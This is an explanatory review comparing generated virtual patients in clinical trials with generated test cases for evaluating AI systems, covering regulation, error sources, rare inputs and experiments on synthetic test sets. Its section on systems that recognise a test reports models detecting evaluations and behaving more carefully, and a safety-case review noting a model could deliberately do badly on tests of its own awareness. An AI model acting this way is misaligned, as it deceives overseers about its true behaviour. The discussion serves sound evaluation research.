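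The two sides agree on most of the statistics. Bertolini and colleagues accept that single-arm trials provide weaker evidence than randomised trials, and that the results of single-arm trials depend on assumptions about unmeasured differences. They point out that companies already run such trials, mostly to decide early whether a drug deserves further work. Many of these trials have no formal comparison group, or rely on matching. A well-tested prediction model can improve on both, and if it wrongly favours a drug, a later randomised trial can correct the mistake. This is a reasonable argument for using such models in early decisions, but it doesn't answer Fisher's objection when the single-arm trial is itself the evidence for approval.

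Fisher sets the standard too high by requiring the model to generalise exactly. The error only has to be small compared with the treatment effect, and investigators can calculate how large an error would explain the whole result. If a drug appears to save 15 points on the functional scale and experts on the disease can't identify anything that would cause an error of more than three, the drug almost certainly works, although the size of its benefit remains uncertain. If the apparent benefit is only two points, an unnoticed change in care could easily account for it.

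### What European and American regulators accept

In September 2022, the EMA accepted PROCOVA for the primary analysis of randomised phase 2 and phase 3 trials with a continuous outcome, such as a score on a memory test. It found that, with a large enough sample, type 1 error, unbiased estimation and coverage don't depend on how well the model predicts. A company may enrol fewer patients based on the expected gain if its calculation allows for uncertainty and the trial remains large enough for its other purposes.

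The agency did not approve any procedure for building the model. It also declined to say how accurate such models are in general, because some outcomes may be unpredictable and new treatments may make old data useless for predicting a control arm. Companies have to establish both points for their own disease. According to Yang, the FDA's final 2023 guidance on covariate adjustment supports the same use of predictions in the United States.

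Replacing the control arm has no comparable approval. The FDA's 2023 document on externally controlled trials focuses on individual patient data from other trials, registries, health records and insurance claims. It defines external controls as real people, which excludes outcomes predicted by a model. Even with real patients, the agency thinks these trials are unlikely to produce credible evidence in many situations, and it tells companies to choose a more suitable design in those cases, however rare the disease. The agency also says that companies cannot eliminate unmeasured confounding in these trials, and that results are more likely to be convincing when the expected effect is large.

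The FDA allows exceptions. If doctors know that a disease never improves without treatment, past experience can serve as the control. Cancer investigators often use tumour shrinkage as the outcome in single-arm trials because tumours rarely shrink without treatment. The agency wants companies to choose the external controls and the analysis before the trial begins, so that they can't pick the comparison group that makes the drug look best. It also advises against external controls in non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a drug is not much worse than an existing one.

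In *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the FDA asks a company to define the question, specify the AI model's role in answering it, and provide evidence in proportion to the risk. The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The agency does not endorse any particular AI technique. Yang rates PROCOVA low on influence because randomisation and real outcomes support the result, but rates replacing the control arm in an application for approval near the top on both influence and seriousness. Bertolini and colleagues agree that the consequences are always high in such an application. They argue that AIPW can reduce the model's influence when recent and relevant patient data are available, but that the decision depends almost entirely on the model when its predictions are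 used alone.

Both FDA documents were still non-binding drafts in late 2026. The agency's page for the external controls guidance marks it as a draft, and FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which covers 12 January to 20 October 2026, lists no final version of either document. It does list a new draft on Bayesian methods, which investigators can use to bring earlier data into a trial. The agency's drug centre plans further guidance on AI, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. The strongest pressure for flexibility concerns rare diseases, where investigators may struggle to find enough patients for two arms. A few respondents commenting on the design of rare disease trials asked the FDA to reconsider its focus on randomised trials, according to RAPS's *Docket commenters call for flexibility in rare disease trial design and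 evidence*.

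## Where the comparison between trials and AI evaluation fails

In a virtual control arm, the generator produces the patient's outcome as well as the patient, because researchers can't give a placebo to a simulated patient and observe what happens. Testers of AI systems can observe a real output even when the input is generated. For example, they can send a generated customer complaint to the chatbot they are testing and read its reply.

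The reply depends on the chatbot as well as the complaint, so it can reveal something that the generator's source sample didn't contain. Dale and colleagues similarly allow that human labellers add new information when they judge generated records. But the information theorem still applies to the complaints themselves.

AI developers can run a new model on old inputs, and OpenAI has used this to forecast how often new models will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recorded ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Trial investigators can't do the equivalent, which would be to go back to last year's patients and treat them again with this year's drug. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the forecast rates correlated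 with the rates after release at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

The advantage shrinks if the generator also supplies the correct answer. Suppose the hospital with the sepsis detector generates 100,000 patient records. It can run the detector on each one, but the generator also made up whether each patient had sepsis, so the test compares a real output with an invented diagnosis. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) proposes a testing method that works this way, with CTGAN producing both the records and their labels. A chatbot's explanation of how to make a poison is easier to judge, because a reader needs only the request and the reply.

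The difference also shrinks when the AI system interacts with simulated people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models acting as customers with 451 real people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers gave more information at the start than real people did and objected less when something went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing one simulated user with another changed an agent's success rate by nearly nine percentage points. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found average scores from 0.644 to 0.796 for a single agent, depending on the simulated user. The simulated users' most common fault, giving information away too early, barely changed the agent's pass rate, so testers would not notice it from the scores. The agent's actions in such tests are real, but they partly reflect a generated conversation, so the result is closer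 to that of a virtual patient.

Better simulation can reduce this problem. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the software tools that a coding agent calls. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access. When another model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without these aids. Much of this realism came from records of the agent's actual environment.

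### Three parts of the error

An estimated failure rate can be wrong because the test has the wrong mix of inputs, because the verdicts are wrong, or because there are too few runs. Let F be the true failure rate in use and F′ the true failure rate over the inputs that the generator produces. Let V be the rate of failures that the judge would report over an unlimited number of those inputs, and V̂ the rate it reports in the actual test. Then

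V̂ − F = (F′ − F) + (V − F′) + (V̂ − V)

The three brackets are the errors from the mix, the verdicts and the number of runs. More generation shrinks only the last one.

For an agent, the mix includes what tools and users send back during a task. The first bracket also includes any difference between how the system runs in the test and in use. Such differences seem to have caused the largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts. Williams and colleagues predicted that the model would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They suspect the main problem was their software for generating replies, which differed from the live product's and which they have since corrected. Without any such mismatch, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Old inputs also distort the mix. When the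 researchers replaced recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

Language models that write test inputs can produce the wrong mix of inputs even when they can describe the right one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model could correctly describe a 70–30 split between two answers but did not reproduce such splits when called repeatedly for one answer at a time. In some cases, the model's most likely answer was more than a million times as likely as its second. Changing the sampling settings and prompts did not solve the problem. A tester who wants 2% of prompts to be about medication should therefore set that share outside the model and request each type of prompt separately.

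*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a judge's verdicts by two rates: how often it catches a real failure and how often it flags an acceptable response. Suppose a system fails 0.5% of the time, and the judge catches 80% of failures but also flags 1% of acceptable responses. The measured failure rate will be about 1.4%, and most of the flagged responses will be false alarms. With 100,000 cases, the usual 95% interval runs from about 1.3% to 1.5%, well above the true rate.

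Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much testers understate their uncertainty when they ignore the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of cases grew. The simulation studies of generated patients showed the same pattern, but in the Chatbot Arena data the responses were real and the unmeasured error was in the judging.

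### A rare type of input

Suppose that 2% of a system's inputs belong to a rare type on which it fails 20% of the time, and that it fails on 0.1% of the others. The true failure rate is

0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.5%

and four-fifths of all failures come from the rare type. If the testers run the system on 300 real inputs, the standard error is √(0.005 × 0.995/300), or about 0.41 percentage points. They have a 22% chance of seeing no failures at all.

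Suppose the testers have a generator that reproduces each type of input perfectly but must learn the two shares from the same 300 inputs. With unlimited runs and correct verdicts, they can measure the failure rate on each type exactly. The only error left is in the share of rare inputs, which has a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98/300), or 0.81 percentage points. Each extra point of rare inputs adds 0.199 points to the overall failure rate, so the estimate of that rate has a standard error of 0.81 × 0.199, or about 0.16 points. Without the generator, the testers would need about 1,900 real inputs to do as well.

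| Real inputs in the source sample | Standard error, real inputs only | Standard error, perfect generator | Chance that the rare type is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 points | 0.39 points | 36% |
| 100 | 0.70 points | 0.28 points | 13% |
| 300 | 0.41 points | 0.16 points | 0.2% |

Kaur gives a formula from survey statistics that leads to the same limit. If each source input has m variants, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two variants of the same input, then n cases are equivalent to n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. In this example ρ is about 0.16, so with 300 source inputs the effective number of cases can never exceed 300/0.16, or about 1,900, however many variants the testers run.

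This result depends heavily on the assumption of a perfect generator. If every rare input has the same 20% chance of failing on each run, the testers don't need a generator, because running the 300 real inputs many times would also give a standard error of 0.16 points. If instead a fifth of rare inputs always fail and the rest never do, repeated runs add no information. The generator then has to produce rare inputs unlike the six or so in the sample, in the right proportions, but a generator built from that same sample has little data to learn them from. If it only rewords those six without changing the results, the standard error stays close to 0.41 points.

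van Breugel and colleagues accept that a generator fitted to the test set adds no new information. They argue that it can still reduce the error for small groups by applying patterns learned from the whole test set, which is the smoothing gain that particle physicists call amplification. But they warn that the method may fail when there are only a handful of samples, and with 50 source inputs the expected number of rare ones is one.

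There is also a 36% chance that those 50 inputs contain no rare ones. A same-sample generator then has no rare inputs to copy, and testing converges on a failure rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the true rate. Reweighting the results can't correct this. Li and colleagues extend their testing method to inputs drawn from a different mix by giving more weight to those that are more common in use than in the test. This requires the ratio between an input's frequency in use and its frequency in the test to be known and bounded, but the ratio is infinite for a type that never appears in the test.

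Even a large source sample goes out of date as usage changes. If the rare type grows from 2% to 4% of use, the true failure rate rises to about 0.9%, but test cases generated from the old shares would still give an estimate of 0.5%.

### Finding failures and ruling them out

One confirmed failure disproves a claim that an AI system never fails, wherever the input came from. This makes generated cases far more useful in AI evaluation than the clinical record suggests, since a virtual patient's death after taking a drug is not evidence that the drug is deadly. Testers can also use a generator to focus on the rare type. Running just 20 generated inputs of that type gives them a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure, compared with 78% for 300 ordinary inputs.

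Passing generated test cases proves much less. Kaur points out that a test without failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for the mix of inputs in the test. A system could pass every test case and still fail on nearly every real input if the inputs it fails on are common in use but almost absent from the test. Ruling this out requires an assumption about how the test inputs relate to the real ones, which has to come from outside the test.

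Even when the mix is right, a clean result, meaning one with no harmful responses, is weaker evidence when the failure would be rare. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts and two possible harm rates, one twice the other. If the higher rate is 1%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 10,000, a clean result is less than 3% more likely under the lower rate, while a single harmful response is almost twice as likely under the higher one.

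Kaur also concludes that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed harm. This is true but easy to misread, because testers would expect about five harmful responses in 520 at that rate. Seeing only one therefore also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about seven. Neither result shows that a few passes can cancel out a confirmed failure.

A pass can be informative if the test is good at exposing the problem. Suppose a skilled team could elicit a dangerous behaviour from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team tries once and fails, that result is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to provide equally strong evidence at a harm rate of one in 1,000. But the team can only know the 90% figure by trying its methods on a model known to have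 the problem, and few laboratories report doing this.

Evaluators also need to check a failure on a generated input before counting it. The judge that wrongly flags 1% of good responses would raise about 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 cases. Evaluators must also check that the system could receive such an input. If the sepsis detector fails on a patient with an impossible combination of blood pressure and heart rate, doctors may have no reason to care. Almost every large AI system fails sometimes, so a confirmed failure often gives engineers something to repair without showing whether the failure rate is acceptable.

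### Testing the same system twice

A patient who takes a drug cannot live through the same weeks again without it. Some trials give each patient two treatments in turn, but the disease may change in the meantime, or the first treatment may still be having an effect when the second begins. Testers can usually reset an AI system, change one detail of the input and run it again.

The hospital could take 1,000 generated records, switch each patient's recorded sex and see how often the sepsis warning changes. This test doesn't require a correct diagnosis, so invented labels aren't a problem. If the detector always gives the same output for the same record, any change must come from the altered field. Doctors still have to decide whether a change is a mistake, since sex might be relevant to the diagnosis. The share of warnings that change may also be different among real patients.

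Testers can also run two systems on the same inputs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the same and notes that the error could fall to zero if the two models' results were perfectly correlated. Suppose an old version fails on 50 of 1,000 inputs and a new one on 30, with 25 failures in common. The new version's failure rate is two percentage points lower. The standard error of that difference is 0.54 points if the testers pair the results and 0.88 points if they treat them as separate samples.

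AI systems change often. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) contrasts them with drugs, which usually have a stable chemical composition. Evidence about one version of an AI system may not apply to the next, but engineers can repeat the same tests after every update, which is more often than any drug company could repeat a trial. Generated inputs are therefore more useful for comparing versions than the record of virtual controls would suggest. A fault in the inputs affects both versions, much as an error in a prognostic score affects both arms of a randomised trial.

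But the fault cancels out only if it affects both versions equally. Suppose an update halves the failure rate on ordinary inputs from 0.1% to 0.05% but raises it on the rare type from 20% to 25%. A test set without the rare type would show failures falling by half, while the overall rate in use would rise from 0.50% to 0.55%. Williams and colleagues found that a poor mix of test inputs also weakens comparisons between real models. When they used the old WildChat conversations to predict which of two OpenAI models would misbehave more often, they were right only 63.9% of the time, although some of those pairs may have differed very little.

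### The worst case

A trial's main result is usually an average over patients. Safety engineers may care more about the worst thing a system can do, especially if someone is trying to cause it. Nobody selects the patients whom a drug will harm most, but an attacker can search for the prompt that makes a model most dangerous and share it, so it hardly matters how often that prompt appeared in past use.

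When testers search for inputs that make an AI system fail, the inputs don't have to match the target population, so the poor record of virtual controls at reproducing averages is largely irrelevant. But a generator fitted to ordinary records is badly suited to this search because its training favours what is common in those records. Testers usually need something from outside the sample, such as an expert's knowledge of attacks or a program that adjusts each prompt based on the system's last reply.

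If such a search finds nothing, the testers still don't know how bad the worst case is. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to deceive its overseers. According to the review, developers of systems capable of severe harm typically have to demonstrate a failure probability of around one in a billion, and no known method in conventional engineering can do this by testing inputs and outputs alone. By the calculation behind Kaur's figure of 299 prompts, demonstrating that rate would take about three billion passes on representative inputs. A generator might be able to supply that many inputs, but nobody could confirm that they were representative at such a fine scale.

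Discovering every kind of failure is hard even when failures are common. Li and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a new type of failure. They tested the method on real coding-agent sessions, which they had sorted into 538 types of failure. With perfect verdicts, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that this chance was below 10%. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that simulation has a similar limit, since a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

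Medicine has also faced rare and severe harms. Kaur recalls that early drug approvals treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety, and that disasters such as thalidomide led to stricter requirements. The contrast with AI is therefore one of degree. Regulators in both fields look for rare harms, but only AI testers can do so by running the system on cases that nobody has yet encountered.

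### Systems that recognise a test

Many trials hide from patients whether they are getting the drug or the placebo, because knowing could change how they behave or report their symptoms. Testers have more trouble hiding a test from an AI system. In the study by Williams and colleagues, a model classified at least 98.9% of sessions from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of sessions from real use. If a system behaves more carefully when it detects a test, the measured failure rate is too low, and adding more cases of the same kind won't correct it.

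Generated cases are less useful than virtual patients in one respect, because an AI system may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, which a virtual patient cannot do. This mainly makes passes less reliable, since a system that fails after recognising a test has still failed. Kaur argues that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it detects a test, all the results depend on that one decision, and combining many tests can't add more information than the decision allows.

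The DeepMind review found that nine of the 11 tests of the model's awareness of its own situation measured essentially the same ability, which was noticing that a task was impossible without changing a configuration file. It also objects that the safety case assumed what it set out to show, because a model with even modest strategic awareness would have the means and the incentive to do badly on tests designed to detect that awareness.

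A model tested before release will not necessarily recognize the test. When Williams and colleagues had a model continue real conversations, all three of their measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of those from real use. This objection weakens as testers make generated inputs more like such conversations. But when a dangerous situation has never occurred in real use, testers have no real conversations to start from.

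### Fixed protocols and changing test suites

Before a trial begins, its protocol specifies the main outcome, the patients to be analysed and the statistical method. Kulynych and colleagues argue that adding generated patients makes these protocols "theoretically meaningless", because the analysis then includes patients who were not recruited under the protocol. AI developers often have no such protocol. They add cases, rewrite the judge's instructions and repair the failures they find, then test again.

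A large number of generated cases is less trustworthy as evidence when a team uses the same cases to choose between versions of a system. Suppose a team tries 20 versions on 1,000 cases. Each version has a true failure rate of 3%, and the versions' failures are unrelated. The best version will typically score about 2% by chance. The team can check this by generating another 1,000 cases, on which the chosen version would fail about 3% of the time. Trial investigators can't get a fresh set of patients so easily. But if the team has adapted the system to patterns in the generator's output, such as a narrow range of phrasing, the new cases will share those patterns and won't reveal the problem.

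Selection also affects claims about where a system fails. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, 2026) tests such claims by requiring each pattern to exceed a threshold based on decoy patterns, then appear again in separate examples with a minimum size chosen in advance. On samples from two public benchmarks, a standard search method found groups of questions with high error rates, but the stricter procedure confirmed none of the patterns that Repantis had chosen to test. In simulations with no real patterns, however, the procedure could report more false patterns than an established statistical correction, depending on the number of decoys.

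Developers can adopt stricter rules without giving up repeated testing. Li and colleagues' method remains valid when a developer checks the results after every session and stops as soon as the upper limit is low enough. Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses in advance and froze their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, although they had updated their method after the model's release. The results did not support one hypothesis, because the forecasts were overall no more accurate than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model.

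## Machine-learning experiments that compare generated and real test sets

Machine-learning researchers can check an estimate based on generated cases much more directly than trial investigators can. If they have plenty of labelled data, they can set most of it aside, estimate a model's accuracy from generated cases, and compare the estimate with the model's accuracy on the held-out real records. For a model that is right 85% of the time, accuracy measured on 20,000 real records has a standard error of a quarter of a percentage point.

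In most of these experiments, the generator produces both the inputs and their labels (the answers counted as correct), so the labels can be wrong as well as the mix of cases.

### The leak between generated training and test data

Suppose the hospital with the sepsis detector can't release patient records, so it publishes generated ones. A researcher elsewhere trains a model on some of them and tests it on the rest. This split is standard practice with real data, but it can badly overstate accuracy when the data is generated, as van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar showed in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors* (2023).

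A generator can overfit, meaning that it reproduces accidents of its source sample. If the hospital's only four patients on an unusual pair of drugs all happened to survive, the generator may produce hundreds of such survivors. A model trained on its output learns that patients on these drugs survive. The model then scores well on test records from the same generator, which repeat the accident, but what it learned may be useless for real patients.

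To measure this leak, van Breugel and colleagues divided each of five datasets into real training and test records. They fitted up to 20 copies of CTGAN to the same training records, each from a different random start, and split each copy's output into a training part and a test part. They then trained a neural network on one copy's training part and scored it on the real test records, on the same copy's test part, and on the other copies' test parts. The table gives averages over 20 runs, where 1 is a perfect score.

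| Dataset | Real test records | Same generator | Other generators (20 copies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons (artificial points) | 0.775 | 0.892 | 0.753 |
| Circles (artificial points) | 0.508 | 0.819 | 0.506 |
| Census income | 0.785 | 0.784 | 0.775 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.711 | 0.877 | 0.769 |
| Covid-19 | 0.912 | 0.832 | 0.815 |
| Mean | 0.738 | 0.841 | 0.724 |

Testing on the same generator's output gave too high a score on three of the five datasets. On Circles, the network did no better than guessing on real points but scored 0.82 on generated ones.

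The leak also changed which model looked best. Van Breugel and colleagues compared seven kinds of model on the prostate cancer data. On real patients, logistic regression, the simplest of them, came first, followed by a small neural network, a random forest and XGBoost (the last two combine many decision trees). On the same generator's test records, these four ranked in the reverse order. The score of a deep neural network, which was last on real patients, rose the most, from 0.77 to 0.85, while the score for logistic regression hardly changed. Flexible models can learn more of the accidental patterns in a generator's data. CTGAN is itself a neural network, so its patterns may be especially easy for another neural network to learn.

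Testing on other generators helps because separately trained copies are unlikely to share all their mistakes. It restored the correct order of the seven models with 5, 10 or 20 copies and reduced the average absolute error in the scores from 0.135 to 0.038. But it made the Covid-19 estimate slightly worse, and the prostate cancer estimate was still too high. All the copies are trained on the same real records, so if those four patients survived by luck, every copy may reproduce that result. Van Breugel and colleagues acknowledge that some leakage remains for this reason, and that copies of one type of generator may share systematic errors.

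### Image generators that predicted real test error

Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, found that generated images could predict the accuracy of image classifiers surprisingly well, even though the generator was fitted to the classifiers' own training images. They used two image collections, Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. For each collection, they used a generative adversarial network to produce new labelled images. They then took a classifier's accuracy on those images, without any adjustment, as their prediction of its accuracy on the real test set.

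The reported R² values, 0.804 on CIFAR-10 and 0.918 on Tiny ImageNet, imply typical prediction errors of about 44% and 29% of the standard deviation in true accuracy across the classifiers. The generated images also ranked about 93% of pairs of classifiers correctly on CIFAR-10 and 90% on Tiny ImageNet. In a further test with 756 classifiers, the R² values were between 0.928 and 0.995.

The main difference from the leak is that these classifiers had learned from real images. They could not have learned the generator's quirks, so they had no advantage when the test images contained those quirks.

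The generator also had to avoid copying its training images. In one group of 216 classifiers, most got at least 97% of their training images right. If the generator had only repeated those images, as a bootstrap does, the predicted accuracy for these classifiers would have been at least 97%, whatever their accuracy on real test images. The method works only if the generated images are new to the classifier and about as hard to classify as new real images.

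Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that the images met this condition. They compared sets of images using the features that trained classifiers extracted from them. By this measure, the generated images were closer to the test images than the training images were, although the generator had never seen the test images. This may be because training adapts the classifiers to the training images and makes those images' features untypical, while the generated and test images are both new to the classifiers.

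These results are consistent with the information theorem. The 50,000 training images contain a lot of information about what similar images look like, but a classifier that has almost memorised them can't be tested on them directly. The generator offers another way to use that information. It also benefits from prior knowledge because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, its designers had tuned its default settings for datasets like CIFAR-10.

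The conditions were also favourable because CIFAR-10 has thousands of training images per class and its test images come from the same collection. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on tasks from a 2020 competition, they beat the three leading teams on four of six tasks, but they left out two others, which used pictures of flowers and pets. Those two tasks had small training sets and very uneven class sizes, as safety testers' data often does, and standard generator training did not suit them without a lot of adjustment.

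A small change in how the generator was trained could also make the predictions inaccurate. When Zhang and colleagues randomly cropped and flipped the real images while training the generator, the predictions stayed accurate for classifiers that had also been trained on cropped and flipped images, but were clearly wrong for the others. Without a real test set, nobody would have known which predictions to trust. Like any same-sample generator, this one should fail if its source sample omits a type of input that matters in use.

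Later experiments on tables of records gave weaker results, with generated tests more accurate than real ones where real test records were scarce but less accurate elsewhere. In an appendix to *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel and colleagues fitted the generator CTGAN to the training records of models that predict income from census data. They compared the estimated accuracy for each racial group with the accuracy on a large set of real records. For the largest group, with 86% of the records, the generated tests were off by about 7 percentage points with four of the models, while an ordinary real test set was off by about 1. For one of the two smallest groups, with 1% of the records, the generated tests were off by 1 to 3 points and the real ones by 7 to 12.

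Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on bank records in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*. They fitted three kinds of generator to the training data of three classifiers. All nine estimated error rates were too high, by 0.7 to 5.5 percentage points, when the true rates were about 10%. Gradient boosting, another method that combines decision trees, had the lowest error on real records, but the neural network had the lowest estimated error with all three generators. The true error rates of these two classifiers differed by less than a percentage point, so ranking them correctly was hard.

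### 3S testing for small groups and new populations

The appendix experiment was a variation on 3S testing, a method developed by van Breugel and colleagues. 3S testing uses a generator that learns patterns from the whole test set to estimate performance on small groups or under changed conditions. In the standard version, the generator never sees the training records. The researchers typically had 2,100 real test records and checked their estimates against another 19,600.

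Generated records gave better estimates than real test records of how accurate a model would be for people resembling one particular person. Estimates from the ten most similar real test records were off by 15 to 18 percentage points on average, compared with 8 or 9 points for estimates from generated records. But in the worst case for gradient boosting, both estimates were off by 50 points.

For groups defined by two characteristics, such as race and sex, van Breugel and colleagues report an average error of 11.9 points with generated data and 20.3 with real data. They counted only groups with at least 100 records, and with 100 records sampling error alone should average no more than about 4 points. Something else must have contributed to the 20.3-point error, so the comparison is poor evidence that the generator removed sampling error.

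The method can also make an estimate much worse. In one comparison, CTGAN's estimate was within 0.3 points for the largest racial group in the census data but off by 17.6 points for the second largest. That group had roughly 190 real test records, enough to measure accuracy with a standard error below 4 points. TVAE's estimates were off by 24 to 38 points for every group. A similarity score correctly ranked CTGAN above TVAE, but it was calculated over the whole dataset and so did not reveal CTGAN's large error for the second-largest group.

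Van Breugel and colleagues estimate uncertainty by training five or ten generators and building an interval from the spread of their results. Averaged over five datasets, these intervals were narrower than bootstrap intervals and contained the true accuracy more often. This seems to contradict the poor coverage found in simulations of generated patients. One explanation is that the bootstrap works poorly for small groups. If a model gets all five records in a group right, every resample gives 100% and the interval has no width. But generators fitted to the same test set all share its sampling error, which the spread of their results doesn't measure. For groups with fewer than ten records, the intervals were 10 to 20 points wide, and van Breugel and colleagues advise collecting more data.

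3S testing produced its most impressive results when the models were applied to a different population. Van Breugel and colleagues trained seven models on American prostate cancer patients and estimated their accuracy for British patients. They assumed they knew the British distribution of a few characteristics, such as age, and had the generator fill in the rest from American patterns. The estimates from generated data were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 25.8 for the original American test set and 18.0 for real American records resampled to match the British statistics. They also ranked the models correctly.

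The comparison may overstate how well the method works. In a second experiment, with Covid-19 patients from the south and north of Brazil, the original test set was off by 37 to 39 points for random forests, decision trees and bagging (which also combines trees), but by only 5 points for logistic regression. Tree methods can memorise their training records, so a pattern like this would appear if some of those records had got into the test set. That is only a guess, but logistic regression is the safer guide because it can hardly memorise anything. For logistic regression, the method still reduced the error from 21.1 to 2.9 points for the British patients, but only from 5.2 to 1.1 for the Brazilian ones. In Brazil, the method was also off by 18 points for a neural network.

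The gain under changed conditions depends on outside information (the British or Brazilian statistics) and on the assumption that patients who match on the known characteristics are otherwise alike in both places. When the researchers used only one British characteristic, this assumption failed and the estimates were worse.

### A lower bound on the true error

Hoang Thanh and colleagues wanted a guarantee to go with such estimates. Their method, called OSYN, needs a trained model, a few hundred real test records and a generator. It divides all possible inputs into areas, each containing the inputs closest to one real test record. It then calculates a value that the true error rate F should exceed:

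F ≥ (√(Fgen − ε − B + D) − √D)²

Fgen is the model's error rate on the generated cases. The term ε measures how often the model's result on a generated case differs from its result on the real record in the same area. B allows for the small number of real records, and D for the finite number of generated cases. With many generated cases, D is close to zero, which leaves Fgen − ε − B.

Near a real record that the model got wrong, a generated error adds 1 to Fgen − ε and a generated success subtracts 1. Near a real record that the model got right, a generated success adds nothing, and a generated error adds 1 to both Fgen and ε, so the difference doesn't change. OSYN generates many cases and keeps those that make the bound highest, but even the best choice can't raise Fgen − ε above the error rate on the real records, weighted by the share of generated cases in each area.

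The proof includes a simpler bound, which uses only those weighted real results and is always at least as high as the final bound. The generator therefore helps only by estimating how common each kind of input is. New failures it finds near real successes have no effect.

Generating more cases doesn't remove B either. With 500 equally weighted areas and a 20% risk of error allowed for this term, B is 4 percentage points whether the generator produces a thousand cases or a billion. Hoang Thanh and colleagues stress that the formula doesn't explicitly contain the number of real records. But the method uses one area per real record, so fewer records mean fewer areas and a larger B.

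The theorem also makes assumptions that the method and experiments don't meet. It requires the generated cases to fall into the areas in their true proportions, but OSYN takes the proportions from the generator and then makes them more equal to reduce B. The proof treats the areas as fixed before the real sample is drawn, whereas OSYN builds them around that sample. The real sample should also be random, but in the main experiments the researchers deliberately used 300 records from the more common class and 200 from the rarer one, even though the rarer class made up only 12% of the bank data.

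The researchers tested eight classifiers on each of three datasets, covering credit, bank marketing and census income. All 24 bounds were below the true error rate, by 0.2 to 4.5 percentage points. Resampling the 500 real records usually gave a figure far above the true rate, which is unsurprising because the sample was unbalanced. The researchers didn't compare OSYN with the obvious fix of weighting the two classes by their real shares.

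A more serious weakness is that the researchers fitted the main generator to the same records they used to measure the true error. In the bank data, there were about 31,600 of these labelled records, and anyone with that many could test the model on them directly. Even with the generator fitted to these records, the unadjusted error rate on generated bank cases was 8 to 15 points too high. They also chose one of OSYN's settings separately for each dataset, and their advice on settings comes from a search that compared the bounds with the true error, which a real user wouldn't know.

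An appendix experiment comes closer to real use by fitting CTGAN to the 500 test records alone. The neural network's unadjusted error rate on the generated data was 46.5%, compared with a true error rate of 10.5%. OSYN's bound was 8.3%, correctly below the true error rate even though the generator was very poor. This robustness makes sense if the bound depends mostly on the real results.

A lower bound can show that a model is at least a certain amount worse than its developer hoped, but a safety claim usually needs an upper bound on how often the model fails. Hoang Thanh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no computable upper bound, and they haven't tested the method on text or images.

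### Rankings and scores

A generated test set can rank models correctly even if its scores are wrong, for example when easy questions add ten points to every model's accuracy. *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) gives conditions under which rankings from generated data match those from real data even though the two distributions differ.

Ranking models on generated data still fails if the data favour some models over others, as they did on the prostate cancer records. A wrong order matters less when the models perform similarly. *Synthics* (2026) used artificial data resembling physics problems to choose among 20 settings for a model. On average, the chosen setting was the sixth best on real data. With a simpler generator, it was the tenth best on average, but even that setting could perform nearly as well as the best because many of the top settings were almost equally good.

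Tests written by language models draw on text from outside the test set, and their agreement with human-written tests varies. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), models' scores on generated and human-written benchmarks had a correlation of 0.953, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.966. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.743 between scores. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the questions, the correlation was 0.276 because many questions were too easy. These figures also depend on which models researchers compare, since a very strong model and a very weak one are easy to rank.

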